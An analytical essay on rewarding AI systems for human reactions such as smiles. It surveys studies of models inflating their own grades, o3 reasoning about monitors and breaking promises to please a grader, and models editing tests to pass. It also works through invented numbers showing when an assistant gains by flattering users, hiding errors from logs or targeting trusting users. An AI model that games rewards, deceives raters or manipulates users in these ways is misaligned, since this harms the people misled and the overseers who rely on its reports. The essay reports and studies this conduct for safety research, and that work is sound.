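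This is close to Hibbard's happiness detector, but one level up, where it helps to choose the reward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He wrote that if happiness signals contribute to the reward, the AI could score higher by "forcing or modifying the humans" to give more of them. The lower level, the chosen reward itself, has the same weakness. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker.

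Byrnes pictured the upper level as two buttons, marked "good" and "bad". A small learning system uses the button presses to set the weight on each of, say, 100 measurements, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of Facebook likes. He objected that every combination of these measurements would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, so a clever way of choosing the weights wouldn't help.

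He dismisses the upper level too quickly. A combination that would be disastrous in a superintelligence may be merely annoying in a weak agent, and an annoyed user can press "bad". Silver's paperclip example works for the same reason: people losing their world to paperclips will show honest distress. The safeguard fails when the agent can act on the distress signal itself, because the upper level will record an improvement if the agent sedates users or frightens them out of complaining.

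Byrnes does not need to assume that the agent wants its reward. In the kind of learner he has in mind, a learned "value function" scores plans by estimating how much reward will follow. The estimate may be good in familiar situations and badly wrong in new ones. He gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because their learned values count against it, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. Turner used the same sort of case to show that minds need not chase reward. Byrnes also sees it as a warning to whoever is writing the reward, because the reward can no longer correct an agent that protects its present values from it.

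He thought the worst of this did not apply to the language models of the time. They got most of their behaviour by imitating human writing, so he considered a model seeming kind to be some evidence that it was kind. But he noticed that reinforcement learning was becoming a larger part of their training, and that bad behaviour was increasing with it.

### What trained language models do

Language models also weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He argued that an agent learns to pick up rubbish or tell jokes long before it has any concept of reward, so its early habits cannot be aimed at reward. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward buttons, and about AIs that seize them, before its reinforcement learning begins. By 2025 Turner accepted this and thought reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022.

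The simplest test gives a model direct control of its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A copy rewarded by an outside measure reached about 0.20 on both reward and accuracy. A third version graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. It still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

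The models learned to inflate their grades within 500 rounds of training, but habit is enough to explain this. A model can easily write a top grade by chance, and reinforcement then makes it more likely to write one again. The experiment is better evidence for the point about flattery than for the idea of a machine that wants reward.

The evidence from o3, a much larger OpenAI model, is harder to explain by habit. For OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied copies of o3 saved during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They reported that the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded or monitored, even though successful cheating in training stayed very rare. After safety training, the share of answers with such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in one test,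 but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. The researchers could not yet tell whether the large drop meant that the model's motives had improved or only that it had stopped writing these thoughts down. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, such reasoning appeared in about 0.03% of replies.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) tested the late copy of o3 on prompts in which a stray line hinted that a number the user had not asked for would earn the reward. The model often followed the hint when the line mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost". It also followed hints written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, and it sometimes followed hints even after the instructions had said that doing so was misaligned and unwanted. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that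 the warning was a bluff. Because the behavior persisted across so many changes, it is unlikely to be a fixed response to a familiar cue.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran an experiment much like the one in the right-hand column of the table above. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task.

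| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 78 percentage points, compared with 16 earlier in training, which suggests that it had not simply formed a habit of keeping or breaking promises. The team also tested an OpenAI open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. This time the documents described preferences about coding style, and learning to cheat had raised the model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15. Cheating can also spread more directly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026),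 models that had learned to cheat still did so on harder coding problems, though less often than on easier ones.

These results count against Turner's prediction about habits, at least for o3 before its safety training. He has a partial defence, because in 2025 he distinguished finding an unintended way to satisfy the grader from interfering with the reward itself, and said he had only ever doubted that machines would come to want the reward for its own sake. He pointed to an Anthropic experiment that led a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. In the promise test, the late copy of o3 was likewise trying to satisfy the grader without altering it.

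The results also don't show why the model wanted to satisfy the grader. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being retrained, and Højmark and colleagues say their method does not separate the two. The difference matters because a model that seeks approval to avoid retraining has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer change it. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who had worked on the tests wrote that the right conclusion about o3's goal was "we can't tell what it is", rejecting the comforting view that o3 merely wanted a high score on the current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several similar things such a model might care about.

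Byrnes's predictions have had mixed results. He correctly predicted that more reinforcement learning would bring more trouble. But in the discussion under his essay, he called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would fix very soon without new ideas. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

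All of this evidence comes from language models working on text and code, mostly in short tasks, and the rise over o3's training comes from a single training run. None of the models could change anyone's face or mood, so the experiments don't directly test the column of the table in which the robot can fix people's smiles. They do suggest that a model like the late copy of o3, if rewarded through a happiness detector, would probably pursue whatever the detector accepts more than smiles themselves.

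The upper level of Silver and Sutton's reward relies on users to object when something goes wrong, but their objections might not fix a reward-seeking model. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting such a model may change only its beliefs about what earns reward, not its preferences. Each complaint would then teach the model a little more about what users notice.

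## Which ways of causing a smile count as manipulation?

A machine that pursues smiles might get them honestly. Comedians and flatterers both make people smile, but most people object only to the flatterers. Counting smiles can't separate the two, because they differ in how they get people to smile.

### A working definition

There is no universally accepted definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four elements: incentive (the system gets more reward if it changes people), intent (it plans to change them), covertness (they don't notice how it influences them) and harm.

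An incentive to manipulate people is not enough to count as manipulation, since a system may never act on it. Harm doesn't seem necessary. Making people organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, largely because opting out takes effort, and some people would call that manipulation even if it hurts nobody.

Covertness looks more promising, though it has apparent counterexamples. Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation has to be at least partly hidden, because an influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points to nagging and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though they are easy to notice, as when a teenager nags for a new phone.

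Intent is the criterion for manipulation that is hardest to apply to machines, because they can learn to flatter people without planning to. Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would include accidents, such as a system that tries actions at random and once does something covert and harmful. That objection is fair for a single action, but a system tends to repeat accidents that are rewarded, and the lack of a plan doesn't reduce the harm to the people affected.

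The philosopher Robert Noggle offers a simpler idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Mistake Account. Manipulation works by getting somebody to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a choice against one's own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. A parent who buys the phone just to stop the nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, makes the second kind of mistake. According to the encyclopedia, it is not yet clear that all manipulative pressure works this way, but the account explains why trickery and nagging both count as manipulation.

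*Manipulation* can therefore mean getting a person to smile more by bypassing or misleading their judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition leaves open whether a particular case is wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is has manipulated him, but few philosophers would call that wrong.

### Jokes, placebos and other hard cases

A joke misleads people, but it is not manipulation, because the laugh depends on understanding the joke. The set-up makes the audience expect one thing and the punchline supplies another. The audience came to be misled in this way, the mistake lasts a few seconds, and people laugh when they see through it.

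Suppose a doctor gives you a sugar pill and tells you it is a powerful drug, and you feel better and smile. Your relief is real, but it rests on a false belief the doctor gave you, so this counts as manipulation even if it was kind. The doctor would not have misled you if you had been told the pill was sugar and felt better anyway.

White lies also count as manipulation by this test. Someone who pretends to love the scarf you knitted gets a smile that he would not have got by telling the truth. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen accepts that much everyday tact is manipulation and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. That conclusion is reasonable for a compliment about a scarf, but it is less comforting for a machine that talks to millions of people and is rewarded for every smile, because the machine would then tell small lies as a policy.

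Half-truths can manipulate people even when every sentence is true. A doctor might tell a frightened patient that most people with his disease live for many years, knowing that the patient's scan is much worse than most. The statement is true, but it leaves him with a false belief about his own chances. It is harder to judge a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Both figures report the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. The surgeon has to put one figure first, so some influence is unavoidable. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse shoving a rival out of the door. Similarly, choosing the wording because it makes patients agree, and not because it helps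 them understand, starts to look like manipulation.

The player of a habit-forming game may have no false beliefs. She knows that the game is designed to keep her playing, and she smiles when she wins. If she planned to spend the evening this way, the game has not manipulated her. But if she decides every night to stop at ten and is still playing at one, the game may be getting her to act against her own judgement. As a practical check, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month. The difference between their answer and the time they actually spend can be measured, though it does not prove manipulation.

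### Six ways to get more smiles

Manipulation is only one way a count of smiles can go up without people's lives getting better. Another is *tampering*, which means raising the recorded reaction by interfering with the body, the sensor or the detector.

| How the count rises | Does the feeling come too? | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's life improves | Usually | No |
| The machine picks people who smile easily | Nobody's feelings change | No, but the count misleads |
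| People get a brief pleasure with a later cost | Yes, at first | If they act against their own judgement |
| People believe something false | Yes, while they believe it | Yes |
| People have to look happy | Often not | Not if they knowingly comply |
| Something acts on the face, nerves, sensor or detector | Sometimes | It is tampering |

Hibbard wanted machines to improve people's lives, which does produce smiles. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed that hockey fans smiled after events that favoured their team. But bowlers in the study rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled when they turned to their friends. Among 663 pedestrians, people were much more likely to smile when they were talking, but only slightly more likely in nice weather than in bad. A machine rewarded for smiles in the street would therefore get more of them by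 starting conversations than by improving the weather.

The Teatreneu, a comedy club in Barcelona, tried charging its audience per laugh. It wanted to bring people back after the government raised the tax on theatre tickets from 8% to 21%, according to The Independent's *The comedy club using facial recognition software to charge per laugh*. Chortle's *The comedy club that charges by the laugh* (2014) reports that a tablet on the back of each seat logged the laughs of the person behind it, at €0.30 a laugh up to a maximum of €24. Anybody who didn't laugh paid nothing, so people had a reason to keep a straight face, and their laughter was presumably real.

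The club said that it earned an average of €6 more per person, and that press coverage had brought in more people. The extra money might have come from better jokes or from an audience that had read about the scheme and arrived ready to laugh, and the figures can't separate these effects. A machine could likewise get more smiles by choosing whom to serve, or in what company. The 2026 review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a study in which Chinese children playing a computer game smiled more intensely in teams than alone, while Dutch children did not. A machine that switched from Dutch teams to Chinese teams might record more smiling without making any child happier. Hibbard's warning about averages describes an extreme case, in which the score rises because an unhappy person is no longer counted.

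Laughing gas is a familiar example of a brief pleasure that can lead to later harm. The giggling starts within seconds and the pleasure is real, but heavy users can damage their nerves and lose feeling in their feet. Carroll and colleagues imagine a case with lower stakes, in which a recommender steers people into a long video series because they will feel they have to finish it after watching so much. False beliefs also produce real feelings while people hold them, as in the placebo and scarf examples. A chatbot that learns to flatter its users gets their approval in the same way.

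Pressure works differently because people can look happy without feeling happy. Sociologists call this emotional labour when it is part of a paid job, such as waiting on tables. Digital Camera World's *Smile for the camera! (Or you can't get into the Canon offices)* reported that Canon's Chinese subsidiary installed cameras in 2020 that let employees into the office only if they smiled. Employees also had to smile to book a conference room. Freethink's *Chinese canon employees must pass an AI smile test* quoted a spokesperson's statement to the *Financial Times* that people were mostly "just too shy to smile" and that once they got used to it they kept smiling without the system.

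That is a claim about smiles. The company reported no measurement of anyone's mood and said only that the atmosphere had become positive and lively. Putting on a smile might make people feel a little happier, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature* (Coles, 2017) found that the effects of expressions on feelings were small and variable. An employee who smiles at the door also knows that the camera is checking for a smile and why, so this is closer to coercion than to manipulation. His smile would still raise the reward of a machine that counts smiles.

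### Smiles from an electrode

Surgeons have produced smiles with electricity for medical reasons, so Yudkowsky's machine that wires faces into permanent smiles is less far-fetched than it sounds. In deep brain stimulation, they implant electrodes in the brain and pass a small current through them, most often to treat movement disorders. Okun and colleagues (2004), in *What's in a "smile?"*, stimulated a patient with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder near the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in pleasure. Each time, the patient smiled on the side of the face opposite the electrode and became euphoric. Both effects stopped when the current stopped.

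Haq and colleagues (2011), in *Smile and laughter induction and intraoperative predictors of response*, found that smiles caused by an electric current came with a better mood. Five of six OCD patients smiled, and at higher voltages some of the smiles grew into natural laughter. Higher voltage went with a better mood where the current caused smiles, but tended to go with a worse mood where it did not. The smiles and laughter became rarer in tests one and two months after surgery and were absent from later ones, so this method might have stopped producing smiles for a machine that relied on it.

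Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues (2006), in *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation*, stimulated a different site in one patient, the right cingulate gyrus, a fold on the inner surface of the brain. The patient smiled on one side at low voltage, then on both sides as the current increased, and laughed, but was not amused. Illness can also cause laughter without mirth. *Pseudobulbar laughter as a levodopa off phenomenon* describes a man with Parkinson's disease who had uncontrollable bouts of it, which began in the waiting area before his operation.

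A camera might record much the same face in all these patients. The euphoric patients' happiness was real as far as anyone could tell, as in Bostrom's example of electrodes in the pleasure centres, so the important question is whether they agreed to it. Healthcare in Europe reported that surgeons at Emory University used stimulation that caused laughter and relaxation to help patients through operations they had to be awake for. A machine that did the same to people without their agreement, to raise its score, would bypass their judgement completely.

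Tampering can also change the signal without changing the person. SoftBank (2026) launched a service called SoftVoice to protect call-centre workers from abusive customers. It makes a harsh voice sound calmer without changing the words, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026). This may well make the job more bearable, but the caller is presumably as angry as before. A happiness detector placed after the filter would still record calmer customers.

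### Why an ordinary correlation is not enough

Smiles and happiness are only loosely related, even when nobody is trying to produce smiles. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Faking It Isn’t Making It* and concluded that people are more likely to smile when they are happy, but that the relationship is "weak and variable". People smile to hide anger at the boss, and they feel things they don't show. Separate systems of nerves control spontaneous and deliberate facial expressions, and brain damage can disable either. Some patients can pose a smile but don't smile when something pleases them, and others have the opposite problem.

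*More than just smiling* compared how people express 22 positive emotions and found that only eight had a characteristic expression that included a smile. Admiration had no characteristic expression, so a machine rewarded for smiles would get little reward for giving people something to admire.

Psychologists disagree about how weak the tie between emotions and facial expressions is. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of six emotions, including happiness, and found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it. They concluded that the emotions do not reliably come with their expected expressions. Witkower and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, concluded from the same figures that they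 do, because the effects are larger than most in personality and social psychology.

Both sides are partly right, but they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But it also means that differences in feeling account for only about 9% of the differences in expression (0.30 squared), so expressions give a machine little information about feelings.

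A stronger correlation would not solve the problem, though. Suppose an office has 100 employees, half of them happy. Each morning, 40 of the happy employees and 10 of the unhappy ones smile as they arrive. Since 80% of the smiles come from happy people, a smile is a fairly good sign of happiness. Then the company installs a door that opens only for a smile. All 100 employees now smile, twice as many as before, but nobody is happier, and a smile no longer shows who is happy. The door would have eliminated even a perfect correlation, in which all 50 happy people and none of the others had smiled before.

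The correlation depended on what was making people smile when it was measured, which in this office was mostly good moods and friendly colleagues. As with the tank photographs, results from those conditions could not show what would happen once a machine started using doors or electrodes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Carroll and colleagues say it applies to every proxy.

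Laughter is only loosely connected to amusement when half the audience is laughing out of politeness, but it can still guide a comedian who can get more laughs only by telling better jokes. She would learn much less from the laughs if she could lock the doors until everybody laughed.

Doctors who adjust brain stimulators already face a version of this problem. The 2026 study *Pallidal alpha activity is an electrophysiological biomarker of symptom severity* describes a standard procedure in which clinicians treat mirthful smiling and laughter as a promising sign that the current is reaching the right circuit. Some evidence supports this. Among the six patients studied by Haq and colleagues, those who laughed in more of the tests during surgery had improved more two years later, although smiles did not predict improvement. But the surgeons were following a script, not looking for the setting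 that produced the most laughter. If clinicians began to choose settings that way, they might find places where stimulation helps, or places where it causes laughter without amusement, as it did in Sperli's patient.

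## When does the reward favour manipulation?

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A reward for smiles favours manipulation when the machine's best manipulative policy earns more, on average, than its best honest one. A machine with many ways to manipulate people may therefore still earn more by helping them, and a machine that is bad at helping may earn more by manipulating them, even if it has only one weak way to do so. The same comparison determines whether the reward favours tampering.

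The condition concerns which behaviour the reward favours, but a machine does not always learn the behaviour that would bring the most reward. Turner's agent might never discover face surgery, however much reward it would bring.

In the simplest case, the machine has two options. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models a chatbot that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Its reward is 1 if the rater prefers its answer and 0 if not. If raters approve of the agreeable answer 60% of the time and the correction 45% of the time, a chatbot that maximises its reward will agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of the truth.

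### Paths from the action to the reward

If everything goes as Hibbard intended, the causes form a single chain:

action → underlying state → reaction → detector → reward

On the intended path, the machine does something useful, the person becomes happier and smiles, the detector registers the smile, and the reward goes up. Other paths skip some of these steps. Canon's office door gets people to smile without first making them happier. SoftBank's voice filter changes only the sound that would reach a detector. A machine that rewrote its own detector could raise its reward without a person.

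Flattery is harder to classify because it often does make people feel good. Its path runs through the person's mood, as an honest path would, but it improves that mood through a false belief. Looking only for paths that bypass happiness will therefore reveal pressure and tampering but miss flattery. Detecting flattery requires a picture that shows the person's beliefs separately from their mood.

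*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises such pictures as causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, except that arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe before it chooses.

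In one example, a recommender chooses posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since users click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing users' opinions. The designers want interesting posts, but they don't want the recommender to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable when influencing that variable is a way to get more reward. Everitt and colleagues define this with a thought experiment. Suppose the user sees a cookery post but somehow has the opinions that a political post would have given them. If this mismatch would change the expected number of clicks, then the opinions matter to the reward in their own right. In symbols, there is a control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

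E[reward, with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[reward]

where E is the average over everything the agent does not know. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The recommender can therefore have one over the opinions users hold after seeing its posts. It can't have one over the opinions they held beforehand, because no arrow leads there from its decision. Some remedies work by cutting such a path.

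A recommender with no incentive to change people's opinions may still change them by accident.

The theorem also doesn't determine how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In Hibbard's chain, happiness and the face both lie on a path from the action to the reward, so the same diagram describes a machine that makes people happy and a machine that paralyses their cheeks. We need numbers to tell which of the two the reward favours.

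### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a user brings a problem to an assistant, which receives a reward of 1 for each day the user smiles. If the assistant solves the problem, the user smiles with probability 0.6 on both days, today and tomorrow. If it flatters the user instead, the probability is 0.8 today but falls to 0.3 tomorrow, because by then the user has seen through the flattery. If the assistant can keep the user from seeing through the flattery, the probability tomorrow is 0.75.

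| What the assistant does | Today | Tomorrow | Total over two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Flatters, and the user finds out | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Flatters, and the user does not find out | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.55 |

If only today's reward counts, flattery earns 0.8 and honesty earns 0.6. Over two days, flattery earns 1.1 and honesty 1.2, so the longer horizon deters flattery. But if the assistant can hide what it has done, flattery earns 1.55, which is again more than honesty's 1.2. A longer horizon can therefore make an assistant more honest if it can't hide its flattery, or reward it for hiding what it has done if it can.

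The reward can favour flattery even when the user finds out three times out of four. If the user finds out with probability q, flattery earns 1.55 − 0.45q over the two days, which is more than 1.2 as long as q is below about 0.78.

A discount rate has a similar effect to a short horizon. Suppose tomorrow's smile counts for a fraction γ of today's. Without concealment, flattery earns more reward when 0.8 + 0.3γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which means when γ is below two thirds.

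The table assumes that the assistant makes one choice and keeps to it. If it can choose again tomorrow, and nothing after tomorrow counts, its best policy without concealment is to solve the problem today and flatter the user tomorrow, for a total reward of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The user will recognise the flattery on the third day, when the assistant no longer receives any reward. If more days are added, the assistant flatters later but still does it, because there is always a last day. An assistant that can tell when a customer is about to leave has the same incentive.

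### When people react before they know

Flattery earns 0.8 today because the user smiles before finding out how good the help was. If the assistant's reward depended only on tomorrow's smile, solving the problem would earn 0.6 and flattery 0.3. Silver and Sutton's plan to reward a medical assistant by how much the user's head still hurts relies on this kind of delay. But the delay helps only if users learn the truth in the meantime. If the truth is concealed, flattery still earns more tomorrow, 0.75 compared with 0.6 for solving the problem.

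*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people judge a system after seeing only part of what it did. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train many chatbots. People compare pairs of results, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training then pushes the system towards results that the reward model scores highly.

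In one example, an assistant has to install some software, and the user sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. Trying openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and trying with the errors hidden is worth 0. But when a failure is hidden, the user sees only silence, which they value at −6p, where p is the probability they give to silence concealing a failure. To the user, hiding errors therefore *looks* worth 3 − 3p, which is more than 0.5 whenever p is below five sixths. Even a user who thinks silence is as likely as not to mean a hidden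 failure will train the assistant to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assumed that raters form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and prefer the better-looking result more often the larger the apparent difference. They also assumed unlimited comparisons and observations determined entirely by what happened. Under these assumptions, RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the raters. If the truly best policy looks worse than this one, the favoured policy must have at least one of two faults. With *deceptive inflation*, it looks better partly because it makes raters overestimate its results more than the best policy would. With *overjustification*, it corrects raters' underestimates at the expense of the work itself.

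Deceptive inflation fits the working definition of manipulation, since it raises approval by misleading people's judgement. Overjustification doesn't fit it, so a reward for reactions can also go wrong without misleading anyone. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the student has wasted the meeting.

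The theorem does not show how often either fault occurs. Real raters are less orderly than those in the model, and Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad with them. They find that it disappears when raters see everything that matters. It also disappears when raters know exactly what policy the system follows and reason perfectly about its consequences, since they can then work out how good its results are on average without seeing any of them. Nobody is in that position, but the second case explains why a published record of an assistant's past tricks would be useful, because a user who knows that the assistant hides errors will not take an empty log as proof that nothing went wrong.

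Raters can also miss a mistake because they share it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that models will become more sycophantic if the people who ask the questions also rate the answers, because a user with a false belief is likely to prefer the answer that agrees with it. They did not test this, but it is plausible, and a thumbs-up button has users rate the answers to their own questions.

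### Easy targets

People differ in how suspicious they are, so the reward may favour manipulating some of them and not others. Suppose one user in ten never sees through the assistant's flattery, while the other nine do. Flattering everyone earns an average of 0.1 × 1.55 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.145 over two days, less than the 1.2 for solving everyone's problems. If the assistant has to treat everybody alike, the reward therefore favours solving problems, even though flattery would earn more from the trusting user.

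If the assistant can tell trusting users from the rest, it will flatter the trusting ones and help the others, for an average of 1.235. Its makers would see a slight rise in smiles and an assistant that is honest in 90% of cases. A small random sample of conversations might look fine. The trusting users, who most need protection, get all the flattery and don't complain, because they haven't noticed anything wrong.

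In this example, flattering everyone earns more reward only if trusting users make up more than 22% of the total. If the system can identify the trusting users and flatter only them, a single one is enough. Personal data can also improve honest help, since an assistant that knows you may solve your problem sooner. The same knowledge therefore raises the reward for both manipulation and honest help, and the system still favours whichever total is higher.

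### More options and a harder search

Giving a machine a new option can never lower the highest reward it could earn, because it can ignore the option. But greater ability doesn't always favour manipulation. In the worked example, the ability to conceal flattery raised the manipulative total from 1.1 to 1.55. If the assistant had also received a search tool that let it solve more problems, raising the chance of a smile from an honest answer to 0.8 a day, the honest total would have been 1.6, higher than the total for concealed flattery.

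In the long run, the reward probably favours manipulation, at least for smiles, because honest help can produce only so many of them. A person whose problems are all solved still doesn't smile all day, but a person whose face has been surgically fixed in a smile does. Manipulation has less to add when the reward has a low maximum. If a translator's customers press a button marked "fine" after 99% of jobs, manipulation could raise that rate by at most one percentage point.

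The machine also has to find the manipulative option, so whether the reward favours manipulation can depend on how hard the machine searches. One simple way to use a reward model is to have a chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are honest and score 6, and 10% are flattering. Most flattery is clumsy and scores 4, but one flattering answer in ten is superb and scores 9. Flattery averages only 4.5, and keeping the better of two answers makes it less common. But if the chatbot writes 100 answers, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is superb flattery, which will then be kept over any honest answer.

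| Answers written for each question | Chance that the winner is flattery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Using the reward model to choose the best of a few answers filters out clumsy flattery and makes the chatbot more honest, but choosing from a large number almost always selects superb flattery. Engineers who tested this chatbot with two answers per question would correctly conclude that the reward model worked well at that setting, but they would miss the manipulation that appears when there are many answers to choose from.

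Shapira and colleagues proved the general rule, both for choosing among answers and for the kind of training that raises reward while limiting how far the model moves from where it started. For an idealised version of that training, carried through to its optimum, the result is an exact equation:

change in how often a behaviour occurs = Cov(behaviour, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Here r is the reward, β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. The model's behaviour *before* training determines all of these quantities. When β is small, the sign of the covariance depends on whether the behaviour earns more than its alternative on average. As β grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average.

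The size of the change also depends on how often the model misbehaved initially. If it agrees with a user's mistakes with probability p, the change contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1%. If the model never agrees with mistakes, the factor is zero, so this kind of training would leave it honest even with a badly biased reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour sycophancy. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or objected to a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that gave in to the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that gave in scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts.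 On the rest, which were the majority, selecting for predicted approval made it less sycophantic and more truthful.

The raters' choices determine whether the reward favours agreeable answers on average, but this average need not match what they prefer most of the time. The usual kind of reward model converts a preference into a difference in scores, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose the agreeable answer. Suppose 60% choose it in nine comparisons out of ten, and only 1% choose it in the tenth, where agreeing would be outrageous. The nine mild preferences add about 0.41 each and the strong one subtracts 4.6, so the average is slightly below zero and the reward disfavours agreeable answers on average, even though these raters usually prefer them.

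### When the system can change what people want

So far we have assumed that the user's tastes stay the same. A system that talks to a user every day might change those tastes, and it would get more reward if the new ones were easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he sincerely dislikes it, and the reward is −100. But seeing it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he sincerely likes every further one, for a reward of +100 each time. If the recommender keeps showing them, its total reward is −100 after one step, zero after two, and positive from the third onwards.

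Carroll and colleagues studied a system that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, as a recommender does when it counts clicks. They assumed that the person has only two possible sets of preferences, that the system can switch the person from the old set to the new one but not back, and that nothing happens by chance. They proved that if the new preferences can yield a higher average reward than the system could get by leaving the old ones alone, making the switch is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

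Changing someone's tastes loses the system some smiles at first, but brings it extra smiles every day from then on. If the change loses 5 smiles and then adds 0.1 smiles a day, the system makes up the loss after 50 days. A system that looks only a month ahead would not make the change.

A short horizon can also be dangerous. Clickbait gets a click now but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so it is the best choice for a system with a one-step horizon but not for one with a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues used the two cases to reconcile earlier advice to shorten horizons with advice to lengthen them. A longer horizon gives a system more time to influence people and to benefit from that influence, but it also takes later harms into account, so no single length is safe for every kind of influence.

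The theorem is about influence in general, and some influence is welcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the change seems desirable. Suppose Bob hates exercise, a coach nags him through the first painful session, and he ends up loving it. The mathematics is the same for the coach as for the conspiracy recommender. To call one of them manipulative, we have to look at how it changed Bob's mind, and perhaps also decide whether to believe Bob as he was before the change or as he is after it.

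Scoring everything by what people wanted at the start doesn't help much. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it even after he finds that he hates it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

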